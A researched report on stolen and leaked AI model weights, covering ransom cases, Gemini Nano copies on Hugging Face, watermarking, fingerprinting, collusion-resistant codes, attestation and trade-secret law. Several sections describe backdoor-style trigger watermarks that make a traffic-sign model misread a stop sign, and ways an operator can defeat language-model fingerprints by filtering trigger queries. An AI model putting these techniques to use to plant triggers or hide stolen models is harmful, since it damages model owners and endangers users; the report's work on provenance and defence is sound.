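Thieves steal private models from companies' systems, but in the known cases they have sought ransom rather than sold the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* covers a September 2026 Google report on gangs that stole models, prompts and source code and threatened to publish them. One victim was a health-care organisation that lost its own AI model and pharmaceutical research, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*.

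Ransom has advantages for the thief, because the owner already knows what the model is worth and won't compete by reselling it. But ransom would rarely work with a model from a phone, because the maker already sends the file to every customer, so a threat to publish it has little force.

The nearest thing to a public sale came in May 2026, when a group called TeamPCP offered about 5 gigabytes of files from the French AI company Mistral for around $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes the files as source code for training and running models, and doesn't mention weights. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core code. The group promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to release everything for free if nobody paid within a week. TechRadar does not report that anyone bought the files.

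People openly sell used hardware with models inside, such as the Tesla computers on eBay, but nothing suggests that buyers pay anything for the models.

### Gemini Nano on Hugging Face

On June 16, 2024, a user called wave-on-discord uploaded files extracted from Chrome to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They included a 1.78-gigabyte file containing Gemini Nano's weights. The page had 102 likes by that November. According to its short description, headed *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, MediaPipe, Google's own software for running models, could load the file.

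Other users also posted copies. A user called oongaboongahacker uploaded a file of the same size, and dejanseo, in *gemini_nano_v2 / weights.bin*, posted one of 3.17 gigabytes. *Gemini Nano Safetensors* offered the weights in a common format that many AI tools can read. The conversion took more than seven hours on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory and produced 3.24 billion weights at 32 bits each, or about 13 gigabytes. The 1.78-gigabyte original averages roughly 4.4 bits per weight. The converted file was easier to use elsewhere but contained no more information than the original, and it lacked the code needed to run the model.

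Someone then made another version from that conversion. *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0* describes it as a step towards using the model with other AI software and lists its licence as unknown. At this point people could share the model without opening Chrome.

Few people seem to have downloaded these conversions. Copies of their pages saved around 2025 showed seven and five downloads in the previous month. It is unknown how many people downloaded the original weights, because pages such as *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* did not track downloads.

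Another page with the same title and text was still online in July 2026, about two years after that version of Chrome came out. Its uploader disclaimed ownership of the model and linked to Google's acceptable use policy. A more recent upload, SanFengLee's *gemini-nano-from-chrome*, was online in June 2026. These dates don't prove that the files were still available, because a page can remain after its owner has deleted the weights.

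None of these pages mentions a removal request from Google. Google commented on the Chrome model file in May 2026, when its automatic download became controversial. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reports that the company was introducing an easy way for users to delete the file from their own computers, a change unrelated to the uploaded copies.

Google may not consider the copies on Hugging Face worth pursuing, since Chrome supplies the model for free and newer versions have replaced it. But Google can no longer decide who has the weights or what people do with them, even though nobody paid for a copy. If Hugging Face removed every page, the files already on people's computers would still work.

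### How earlier leaks spread

Three well-known leaks followed a similar course, although none of the models came from a consumer device. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. Its image model soon circulated as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another. NovelAI confirmed the breach but couldn't retrieve the copies, and hobbyists mixed the weights into their own image models.

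Meta began giving its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in late February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a torrent of it. Within another week, a programmer had published software that ran the model on an ordinary laptop. Meta asked websites to take down copies and kept giving researchers access. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

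The third model, Miqu, appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024 under an anonymous account. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older Mistral model. Mensch didn't demand its removal but suggested that the uploader credit the company. The leaked version was quantized, but users soon converted it back to a format they could build on, as others later did with Gemini Nano.

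### Why a stolen copy is hard to sell

A dealer in stolen models has to find a buyer who can't get something just as useful for less. Suppose the stolen model is worth *V* to the buyer and the best free model is worth *V*₀. The file has a probability *q* of being genuine, a fake leaves the buyer with the free model, and the expected cost of getting caught is *L*. The most it makes sense to pay is then

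*P* = *q*(*V* − *V*₀) − *L*.

The buyer also won't pay more than *E*, the cost of extracting the model themselves.

Suppose a stolen face-recognition model would save its buyer $50,000, the lowest yearly price that Sun and colleagues found for an offline licence. The other figures here are illustrative. If a free model would save the buyer $30,000, the stolen file has a 50% chance of being genuine, and the legal risk costs $5,000, the buyer should pay at most 0.5 × ($50,000 − $30,000) − $5,000 = $5,000. If the free model were just as good, the stolen one would be worth nothing to the buyer.

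The low cost of extraction further reduces the price of most models in phone apps. Anyone can download the app, so if its model file is readable, a dealer is selling only the hour or two of work it takes to extract it. A model behind strong hardware protection would be scarcer, but if extraction cost $40,200, as in the earlier Tesla example, the thief would need at least nine buyers at $5,000 each to make a profit.

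Finding nine paying buyers is difficult because each buyer could resell the file. Copying it costs almost nothing, so the first buyer can undercut the original seller, and further resale pushes the price towards zero. The seller therefore has to earn most of the money from the first sale, which may be why TeamPCP promised to sell to only one buyer. Such a promise is worth little because the buyer can't check whether the seller has kept a copy.

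Buyers also have trouble finding out what they are paying for, as the trade in access shows. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, though not necessarily with stolen keys. They tested 24 connections from three services, each sold as access to a named model, and 11 (45.83%) failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but about 37% through the resellers. Of the 17 services the researchers identified, 15 belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time of writing.

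Someone who buys weights can at least test them thoroughly after the sale, and the seller can't later replace them with something cheaper. Before the sale, though, a seller who lets the buyer test the file has handed it over, and the buyer no longer needs to pay. If the seller offers a demonstration on a server instead, the server could be running a different model. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out this problem with selling information. A legitimate seller can rely on contracts and courts, but a cheated buyer of criminal tools is unlikely to go to the police, a malware analyst told Vedomosti.

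Free models limit what a thief can charge for a stolen one, even when the stolen one is better. That limit falls over time, so a thief who wants a high price has to sell quickly. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months, according to Kommersant. People who don't want to run a model themselves can also rent one cheaply. One reseller in Bitsight's study advertised GLM, an open-weight model, for $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95% below the official price of $1.12.

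### Which device models could still fetch a price?

Face-recognition kits are the most plausible product for a black market, because companies already pay for them. Besides the offline licences, Sun and colleagues found a kit for locating facial features that cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 online authorisations. The vendor's server can check each licence when authorisation is online, but with an offline licence the vendor can't tell how many devices are using the kit or whether someone has stolen it.

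A thief might not need to extract the weights from such a kit. Some apps in the same survey shared licences across companies, and a buyer who just wants working face recognition would need only the original software and a copied key.

Fraudsters who want to get past a particular bank's face check might also pay, because a free model is a poor substitute for the bank's own (*V*₀ in the formula is close to zero). The buyer also has a reason not to resell the file: the bank is more likely to notice and change its model if many people attack it. But the bank gives its app to every customer, so a capable fraudster could extract the model from the app directly. A less capable one would probably rather buy a ready-made disguise or altered image than a file of weights.

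A driving model is hard to extract, which should raise its price, but few buyers could use it without the original cameras and processor. A rival car maker that used it would also risk a lawsuit if the model's owner compared the weights.

### Why the lack of known sales is weak evidence

People discover stolen access partly because somebody is billed for it. But running a copied device model costs the model's owner nothing, and a thief who extracts it from a second-hand phone leaves no record on the maker's servers. Even if the maker comes across the model in another product, it still has to recognise the weights as its own.

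The buyers who could pay the most also have the strongest reasons to avoid public forums. A company that wanted a competitor's model could buy it privately from an employee or contractor. Yiruike could have got Douyin's model that way, though other routes are equally possible.

Forum searches can miss the sale of a stolen model even when the seller advertises it. Bitsight's published findings concern hacking agents, jailbreaks, stolen keys and criminal chatbots. A listing for a cracked face-recognition kit might look like ordinary software piracy, or a seller might describe the product as an app or firmware without mentioning the model inside.

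The lack of reports is better evidence against a large, open market than against private sales. Kirk found that sellers of stolen logins make little effort to hide, and several security companies watch the forums where they advertise. If sellers regularly offered models from phones or cars there, one of those companies would probably have noticed. A single private sale to a competitor or a fraud ring would be much easier to miss.

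## Can copies of a deployed model be traced?

A maker that obtains a suspect model can often show whether that model was derived from its own, especially if it can read the weights. It can trace the copy to a specific device only if it put a different mark in every copy, but makers generally ship identical files. No known method can count or locate copies that stay offline.

Tracing a model can mean trying to answer any of four questions:

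- Is this model derived from mine?
- Which device leaked it?
- How many copies exist?
- Where are they running?

Once the maker has a copy, it can examine the file for evidence of where the model came from and which device received it. But the file doesn't record how many times people have copied it. The file also can't send data to the maker, because weights are only data, and a thief can discard the app that came with them.

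### Evidence in the file

The simplest test compares the hash of the suspect file with that of the maker's original. Two different files practically never have the same hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256, so a match shows that the files are identical. A hash would identify the Chrome file that users uploaded to Hugging Face, but not the versions they converted to other formats. Rounding a single weight produces a completely different hash, so the test can't detect that two files are nearly the same.

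Comparing weights works better. Matching weights were strong evidence of copying in the Douyin case, and the pattern of a model's weights can serve as a natural fingerprint. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compared one group of weights in the language model INTELLECT-3 with those in GLM-4.5-Air, the public model it was fine-tuned from. The correlation was about 1.0, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 between independently developed models.

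A maker can also add a watermark to the weights. In a typical scheme, it chooses a secret key of random +1s and −1s, written *k*₁ to *k*ₙ, and reads one bit from the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ:

bit = 1 if Σ *k*ᵢ*w*ᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

To write a 1, the maker shifts each weight slightly in the direction of its key. Suppose it spreads the bit over 10,000 weights with a typical size of 0.02 and shifts each by 0.001. The shifts all push the sum the same way, adding 10 in total. The original weights are unrelated to the key, so they mostly cancel out and move the sum by only about 2 in either direction.

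The same arithmetic explains why quantization does little damage to such a mark. Rounding to steps of 0.01 can move a weight by up to 0.005, five times the maker's shift, but the rounding errors also mostly cancel out, typically changing the sum by about 0.3. A 64-bit mark needs 64 keys, and an unrelated model would match all 64 bits by chance about once in 18 billion billion tries.

To use this evidence, the maker has to read the suspected copy's weights. Huang and colleagues, who built the marking tool THEMIS, consider this often impractical because a thief can encrypt the stolen model. But if the thief ships it in a phone app, the maker can install the app and try to capture the decrypted weights from memory, just as a thief could with the maker's own app. A thief who runs the model on a server is much harder to investigate.

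### Evidence in the answers

If the maker cannot inspect the weights in a suspect product, it can test how the product responds to chosen inputs. To create a trigger-response watermark, the maker trains its own model to give an odd answer to certain secret inputs, such as a photograph with a small pattern in one corner. It can then send those inputs to the suspect product and check for the same answers. The maker can also leave its model unchanged and search for inputs that the model already answers differently from other models.

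A few matches could be luck. Suppose an unrelated model matches each of 20 triggers with probability 0.05. If the triggers are independent, the chance of ten or more matches is

*P* = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 10 to 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* triggers out of 20. This comes to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly once in 100 million trials. An app store could test a million unrelated models and have only about a 1% chance of a single false alarm.

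Real triggers are rarely independent, because they often share one pattern and one target answer. Suppose one unrelated model in 20 gives the target answer every time the pattern appears, and the others never do. Each trigger still matches with probability 0.05, but one model in 20 now produces ten or more matches. Models that started from the same public base or were trained on the same data may also make the same mistakes. A maker should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on many models that were not copied from its own, including some with the same base or training data, rather than calculate it from a formula.

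### Marking apps after their release

Huang and colleagues designed THEMIS for app stores, because many developers don't know how to mark a model themselves. The tool takes the model out of an app, rebuilds the file so that its weights can change, adds a trigger-response watermark and puts the model back. Their fastest method changes only one layer near the output and needs no training. If *X* is the data entering that layer, *W* its weights and *b* its biases, the layer's scores are

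*T* = *XW* + *b*.

For each trigger image, the tool swaps the score of the original label with the score of the secret one. It then solves for weights that would produce the altered scores, *T*′:

*W*′ = *X*⁺(*T*′ − *b*),

where *X*⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest equivalent of dividing by *X* when no exact inverse exists.

The researchers tried THEMIS on 403 Android apps and marked 327 of them (81.14%). They counted an app as marked if it still worked and gave the secret answer to the trigger, so the rate doesn't measure how many stolen models THEMIS would catch. The remaining apps either resisted repackaging or had encrypted models that THEMIS couldn't extract.

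The mark works better when the app store can find suitable data. In tests on three standard image networks with plenty of such data, the marked models gave the secret answer to 93–99% of triggers and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. When the researchers had to make up data because they didn't know the model's labels, the marked models gave the secret answer to 80–90% of triggers. Accuracy on one traffic-sign task fell from 88.06% to 75.30%, which few developers would accept.

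Trigger-response watermarks use the same mechanism as a malicious backdoor. In tests on a traffic-sign app, the trigger made the app classify a stop sign as "bumpy road", "keep left" or "go straight", depending on the marking method. Anyone who discovered the trigger could use it against the app's customers.

THEMIS treats a suspect model as a copy if it gives the secret answer to at least 40% of triggers. The team chose this threshold after testing 100 marked and 100 unmarked models, and no unmarked model came close to it. But with only 100 unmarked models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. That would be far too high for an app store scanning thousands of apps automatically.

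The researchers report that the watermark survived three kinds of distillation. They didn't test fine-tuning or pruning (setting some of the weights to zero), arguing that phone models can't be trained. That assumption is weak, since the REOM tool had already converted most of the phone models in its test back into a trainable form, and THEMIS makes their weights writable. The team wants to restrict THEMIS to authorised app stores so that thieves can't use it to remove watermarks, but has published its source code. Thieves may also have an unmarked copy from before the app store added the watermark, and could compare it with the marked one.

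### What changes to a copy do to the evidence

A thief may alter a model to suit a new product, without meaning to hide anything. In the table below, merging means combining a model's weights with another model's, for example by averaging them.

| Evidence | Fine-tuning | Quantization | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Stops matching | Stops matching | Stops matching | Stops matching |
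| Watermark in the weights | Usually survives | Usually survives | Weakens | Disappears |
| Trigger and secret answer | May fade | Often survives | May fade | Survives only if the new model learns it |
| Natural fingerprint in the weights | Usually survives | Usually survives | Weakens | Disappears |
| Natural fingerprint in the answers | May fade | May change | May fade | May partly survive |

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so evidence spread over many weights tends to survive. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that the owner could still read the whole mark after an attacker tried to make the model unlearn it. A test that relies on one exact answer is more fragile. According to *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), such a test can fail after fine-tuning, pruning, merging or quantization, or when the new operator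 adds hidden instructions to every request.

Distillation produces a new model with its own weights, so none of the evidence in the original weights carries over. A secret answer planted as a watermark may carry over if the thief's questions happen to trigger it, or if the training that planted it also changed the original model's ordinary answers.

An app that uses a stolen model can also hide evidence of the theft. Huang and colleagues warn in their survey that an app could alter the model's inputs or outputs in ways that spoil the ownership test without bothering users. For example, a photo editor that returns only a finished picture never shows the label or confidence score that the model's maker wants to check.

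### How well do fingerprints withstand a deliberate attack?

The most thorough attack on language-model fingerprints, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025), made eight of the ten methods tested fail on every question meant to identify a copied model. The other two failed on 94% and 65% of the questions. The simulated attacker was a company running a stolen model as an online service. It had the weights and knew how the fingerprinting method worked, but not which questions the owner would ask. The owner could only send questions and read the answers. The models had about 1 or 8 billion weights, similar in size to those on phones and laptops.

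The attacks left the fingerprints in the weights but kept the owner from detecting them by questioning the model. A model is unusually confident in a secret answer it has memorised, so the service can watch for this and choose a different word. Against one fingerprinting method, this blocked every match and reduced the model's performance on ordinary tasks by less than 5%. The owner could lower the model's confidence by training the secret answer less firmly, but the model would then be more likely to forget it during later fine-tuning.

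Natural fingerprints had a different weakness. The questions that bring them out are often strings of nonsense, which a small language model can recognise. If *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability the small model gives to token *i* after reading the earlier ones, the score of a question with *n* tokens is

−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ).

Nonsense scores much higher than normal writing. For one leading method, this score separated the fingerprint questions from real users' messages almost perfectly, so the service could refuse to answer any message with a high score.

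The method that did best makes the model slightly favour certain word pairs when it writes about a chosen subject, such as health, so tracing a copy doesn't depend on any single answer. But the model also favoured these pairs when writing about other subjects, where about 35% of texts showed the preference clearly, and this helped the attackers learn which pairs to avoid.

Newer methods try to make the questions and answers look ordinary. *SIF* (2026) describes one for models that take both images and text, and calls removing its fingerprints unrealistic. That is the designers' own assessment, and Nasery and colleagues note that earlier fingerprints were also claimed to be robust.

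An owner has a better chance of tracing a stolen model if it runs in a phone app. The thief would have to put the filter in the app, and an owner who extracted the model could bypass the filter by querying the model directly. Fingerprints have also worked against people who took no such precautions. Nasery and colleagues describe how outsiders used them in 2024 to show that a model called Llama3-V was derived from another developer's model without credit. The makers of Llama3-V withdrew it.

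### Accusing the wrong developer

Ownership tests can also produce false accusations. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) considers a dishonest developer who claims to own a model that somebody else trained independently. Requiring the accuser to register its evidence in advance doesn't prevent this, because the accuser can prepare inputs that many models of the same kind are likely to answer the same way. When *FIT-Print* (2025) tested three fingerprinting methods against this kind of fraud, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

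Evidence from the weights can also be manipulated. HuRef produces a fingerprint by combining a model's weights with a set of input tokens. *SELF* (2025) shows that an accuser who chooses the tokens carefully can make Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B look like Meta's Llama2-7B without changing either model.

In January 2026, the head of Sionic AI caused a public dispute in South Korea by mistakenly claiming that Solar Open 100B, a model by the company Upstage, was derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. The claim mattered because Upstage was in a government programme that required participants to train their models from scratch. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the evidence was a similarity of up to 96.8% between the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale data between layers. Upstage presented its training records at a public event the next day,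 and the accuser apologised the day after that.

The comparison used cosine similarity, which is misleading when all the numbers are positive and close together. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rise and fall in different places. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, is −0.5. Sionic AI later repeated its analysis with Pearson correlation and got about 0.01 for Solar and GLM. The cosine similarity between Solar and Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, was also 0.99.

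Sionic AI added that LayerNorm weights, which make up less than 0.0002% of such a model, can't settle the question either way, and suggested HuRef as one of the better tests. HuRef may be better for an honest investigation, but an accuser who chose the input tokens could still rig the result.

A similar dispute in July 2025 ended less clearly. A group called HonestAGI reported an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei's research division said it had developed its model independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis, which relied largely on the models' attention weights, later disappeared from GitHub. Huawei is not reported to have opened its training records, as Upstage did. Those records would be much stronger evidence than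 a similarity score.

### Thirty bits for a billion devices

To identify the device that leaked a model, the maker has to give each device a slightly different copy. The mark that distinguishes each copy can be short, since 30 bits allow 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) different marks, enough for a billion devices.

In practice the mark should be longer than 30 bits. With a billion customers, almost every 30-bit number would belong to someone, so one misread bit would point to the wrong person. With 60 bits, the billion valid marks would be scattered among more than a billion billion possible ones, and a randomly damaged mark would match a customer's less than once in a billion cases.

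The greater difficulty is collusion, in which people with different copies compare them. Two customers' copies differ only in their marks, so subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where the marks differ. Averaging the copies is even easier and barely affects how well the model works, because they are almost identical. In the earlier example of a weight watermark, shifts of +0.001 in one copy and −0.001 in the other average to zero, which erases the bit.

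*AquaLoRA* (2024) tested whether the marks that identify copies of an image generator survive when two copies are averaged. Where both copies had the same bit, the averaged model gave that bit at least 96% of the time. Where the bits differed, the result was close to random. Two random 30-bit marks differ in about 15 places, so averaging would leave the maker with about 15 reliable bits. If a billion devices each had a random mark, about 30,000 of them would match those bits.

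Studies of other kinds of mark have found similar damage. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that averaging two copies disrupted trigger-response marks more than any other change it tried, while keeping accuracy high. According to *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), several attackers can easily produce an image generator whose mark doesn't reliably match any of theirs. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) got much the same result with two copies of a sound recording, so the problem extends beyond models.

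### Codes that can survive collusion

Collusion-resistant codes rely on the bits that the colluders' copies have in common. If every copy has a 1 in the same position, comparing the copies won't reveal that bit, and the colluders will probably pass it on. The maker can therefore use a long code and look for customers whose bits match the pirated copy more often than chance would explain.

Gábor Tardos published the best-known code of this kind in 2003. For each position, the maker picks a secret probability *p* and gives each device a 1 there with that probability. Suppose *p* is 0.1 at some position and the pirated copy has a 1 there. A device with a 1 gains √(0.9/0.1) = 3 points, and a device with a 0 loses √(0.1/0.9) = ⅓ of a point. An innocent device averages 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The colluders' scores tend to rise because every bit they pass on came from at least one of them. If the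 code is long enough, at least one colluder scores clearly higher than the innocent devices.

The required length is roughly

*m* = *A* × *c*² × ln(*n*/*ε*),

where *c* is the number of colluders, *n* is the number of devices, and *ε* is the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent. The constant *A* was 100 in Tardos's original version, and later ones brought it down to about 5. For a billion devices and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation, the code needs about 550 bits to withstand 2 colluders, 14,000 bits for 10 and 1.4 million for 100. A language model with billions of weights might have room for the longest of these. The average iPhone app model in the 2023 survey, at 0.45 megabytes, has only 3.6 million bits in total.

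*Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) applied these codes to neural networks. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) explains that, to trace a model through its answers, the researchers gave every copy the same triggers but different secret answers. The owner can then run the triggers once on a suspect copy and compare its answers with every customer's code. But a 14,000-bit code would still take thousands of questions unless each answer revealed many bits, so the longer codes are better suited to marks in the weights.

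Another defence is to make the copies incompatible. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) reports that averaging two of its marked image generators severely reduced picture quality. VeilNN, which gives each user a different arrangement of layers to resist adversarial examples, might have a similar effect, but its designers didn't test it for tracing.

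### What a mark could prove

Marking each copy individually conflicts with how makers distribute models. Apple ships the same files across its products, and every customer normally gets the same model from an app. A maker can prepare and sign a shared file once, and download networks can keep copies close to many customers. Individual marks would require a separate file and signature for each device. The maker could instead send everyone the same file with a small patch unique to each device, but the device's owner could use the patch to locate the mark unless protected hardware applied it out of sight.

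Marks are more practical for a small number of business customers. A face-recognition company with 10,000 licensees needs only 14 bits to tell them apart, before adding protection against errors and collusion. The mark in a stolen copy would identify the app it came from, and so the licensee whose protection had failed. It wouldn't identify who took the model, because anyone can download the app.

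The leaked Mistral model known as Miqu is a real example of a marked copy. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* quotes Arthur Mensch describing it as watermarked. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had led the company to the customer whose employee leaked it. Because so few people had received the model, Mistral may have had other ways to identify the source.

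Even an undamaged mark in a copied model would identify only the consumer device that received the model. The maker's records may name the device's first buyer, but that person could have sold it years earlier, lost it or had malware on it. To identify the person who copied the model, the maker would need sales records or other evidence from outside the file.

### Finding and counting copies

App stores are the best place to search for copies of a model, because they already have every app that developers submit and could check each one for known hashes or marked models. The model's owner can also query public online services and look through sites such as Hugging Face. None of these searches can find a copy on a private server or in a factory camera with no network connection.

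Counting copies is even harder, because licence checks and update requests count only devices that contact the maker, and a thief can remove the software that does this. Even a public upload may not provide a usable count, since some of the pages offering Gemini Nano didn't track downloads, and one download can be copied privately any number of times.

A maker could try to estimate how many copies of its model exist by comparing two searches, as biologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. If one search finds 40 copies, an independent one finds 30, and 12 turn up in both, the estimate is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 copies. But the method assumes that every copy is equally likely to turn up. An offline copy cannot appear in either search, so the estimate would cover only the copies that the searches could find.

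## What can makers and courts do after a device is sold?

A maker can refuse to send new models or keys to a device it has sold, but it can't disable a copy that someone has already decrypted. Keeping part of the model on a server gives the maker more lasting control, but the feature won't work offline and the maker receives more data about the owner. The law gives makers limited help, because people in the United States and the European Union may generally take apart a product they have lawfully bought, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers a model's weights.

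### Checking the device before sending the model

Attestation lets a maker withhold a model until a device proves what software it is running. The maker's server sends the device a random number. The device's trusted execution environment (TEE) signs this number, along with a hash of its own software, using a key built into the chip. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved software. If both checks pass, it sends the model encrypted so that only that TEE can decrypt it. The random number changes every time, so an attacker can't record one device's answer and reuse it.

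Huang and colleagues' survey describes a research system, Offline Model Guard, that checks a phone's protected area (its TEE) before sending it an encrypted model. Such a check would stop a thief from downloading the model to an ordinary computer that pretends to be a phone. It can't help if the attacker breaks into the TEE after the model arrives, or has a stolen signing key like the ones TEE.fail recovered.

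Checking a device's identity is weaker than checking its software. According to Kühnapfel and colleagues, a Tesla driving computer and Tesla's servers verify each other's identity. But the team could extract the computer's identity key, so an attacker could probably impersonate the car until Tesla noticed and cancelled the key.

The device needs a connection only to download the model, so attestation is compatible with offline use. How much privacy users lose depends on the signing key. If each device has its own key, the maker can link requests from the same phone. Shared or anonymous keys prevent this but make it harder to cut off one compromised phone. Customers who have modified their own phones may also lose the feature, even if they have no interest in copying the model.

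An app can check its model without a server. MMGuard, another system in the survey, alters a model so that it gives correct answers only with a key derived from the app's digital signature, which would defeat a thief who simply moves the file to another app. It also compares the model's hash with the expected one at startup and does not run a model that has changed. MMGuard added an average of 449 milliseconds to startup and worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. But the checks run on the phone, and Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can study or alter the code that enforces them there.

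### Licence checks, revoked keys and updates

An online licence check requires an app to get permission from the maker's server before running its model. Deng and colleagues found that various kinds of licence check hinder thieves, but Ren and colleagues got around them by letting each app's own code pass the check.

The maker has to decide how long each permission to run the model lasts. With 30-day permissions, a device contacts the server about 12 times a year to renew it. If the maker cancels the licence, an offline device can keep working for up to 30 days, or 15 on average. One-day permissions cut the average to half a day, but they require 365 contacts a year, and the maker learns from these when the owner uses the product. With one-day permissions, the feature would also fail on a weekend trip without a signal.

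Revoking a key works well against a device that still needs something from the maker, but it has no effect on a copy of the model that has already been decrypted. Encryption protects a file only by making a key necessary to read it. After decryption, the weights are ordinary numbers that any computer with suitable software can use without the maker's permission.

Even the original device may keep working after its maker cuts it off. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer stores the key that decrypts its model weights, encrypted under the chip's own key, so it can presumably still load its current weights. Tesla could refuse to send it later versions, but if it did this to every computer it replaced, it would also deny updates to a repairer who had installed one in another car.

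Frequent updates make a stolen copy outdated. They are most useful against someone who has prepared adversarial examples, because an altered image that fools one version may not fool the next. A competitor using the stolen copy misses only the improvements in the new version, which may be small.

Replacing the model in an update adds little to an attacker's costs if the extraction method still works. In the earlier Tesla example, each extraction took $100 of labour once the method worked, so an attacker who kept the computer could copy a new version every month for $1,200 a year. To stop this, an update would have to fix the weakness as well as replace the model. Tesla probably can't fix this weakness with software, because the voltage attack disturbs permanent code in the chip. A customer who received a new 4-gigabyte model every month would also have to download 48 gigabytes a year.

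### Keeping part of the model on a server

A maker can run the first layers of a model on the device and the rest on its own server. Someone who copies everything on the device then gets only part of the model, and the maker can stop serving that device at any time. One system in the survey by Huang and colleagues, HybridTEE, divides a model between a phone's TEE and a protected area on a remote computer, though mainly to save memory on the phone.

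The missing part can be tiny. NNSplitter, one of the schemes that the Collapse attack defeated, keeps 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware, and the model's accuracy falls to 10% if an attacker runs it without trying to replace them. Collapse achieved much higher accuracy, and an attack on a model split between a device and a server could too if the missing layers closely resembled public ones. An attacker could also train replacements for the missing layers on the server's answers, but the maker could count and limit the attacker's requests.

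For a language model, the delay is a bigger problem than the amount of data. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers between layers. At 16 bits per number, a 512-token prompt comes to about 4 megabytes, which a phone can send quickly. But the phone and the server must then exchange data for every new token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 200-token answer takes 10 seconds longer.

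Splitting a model can also reduce privacy more than it seems to, because the intermediate results may reveal the original input, as in the image reconstruction that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe. Splitting therefore removes much of the reason for running AI on a device.

Splitting a task between the device and a server makes more sense when the task already involves a server. When a customer opens an account, a bank could let the phone check that the face is in view and well lit, then make the fraud decision on its own computers. The customer needs a connection anyway, and a thief who copied the phone's model would learn little about how the bank decides.

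### Taking apart a product you own

Suppose someone buys a used driving computer on eBay, gets past its startup checks, copies the decrypted weights and posts them online. The maker would probably consider trade-secret law first.

Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Weights can qualify, and a lawyer argues in Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* that those of leading models comfortably do. The argument is harder for an unencrypted model in a phone app, because anyone can download the app and open the file. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, lists encryption among the usual reasonable measures,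 so encrypting a model can help its maker in court even if it only delays a thief.

Trade-secret law forbids only certain ways of getting a secret. The US definition of "improper means" includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and it expressly excludes reverse engineering. Most states have their own version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Fish & Richardson's *IP Law Essentials* explains that the Act's comments accept reverse engineering if the person obtained the product fairly, for example by buying it openly. On a straightforward reading, a buyer who extracts a model's weights by reverse engineering the device has acquired them lawfully and can also disclose them.

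The maker could reply that reverse engineering means working out how a product was made, whereas the buyer copied a finished file. It could also point out that the statute excludes reverse engineering and "any other lawful means of acquisition", which suggests that the reverse engineering must be lawful too. A remark from the 1996 congressional debate, quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136. Defenses*, supports this reading. According to the remark, replicating a secret is acceptable if the person gained access lawfully and violated no copyright or patent. The buyer's position may therefore depend on whether getting past the startup checks was legal.

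How the buyer got the computer and the weights also matters. If the buyer used a key extracted from the computer to request newer weights from Tesla's servers, that would look much more like misrepresentation than reverse engineering. A buyer who knew the computer was stolen, as Tesla says some of its old ones were, would have trouble claiming to have obtained it fairly.

European law starts from a similar position. *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. It prohibits the unauthorised copying of electronic files that are "lawfully under the control of the trade secret holder". That clearly covers files on Tesla's servers, but it is much less clear that Tesla controls a file inside a computer somebody else owns.

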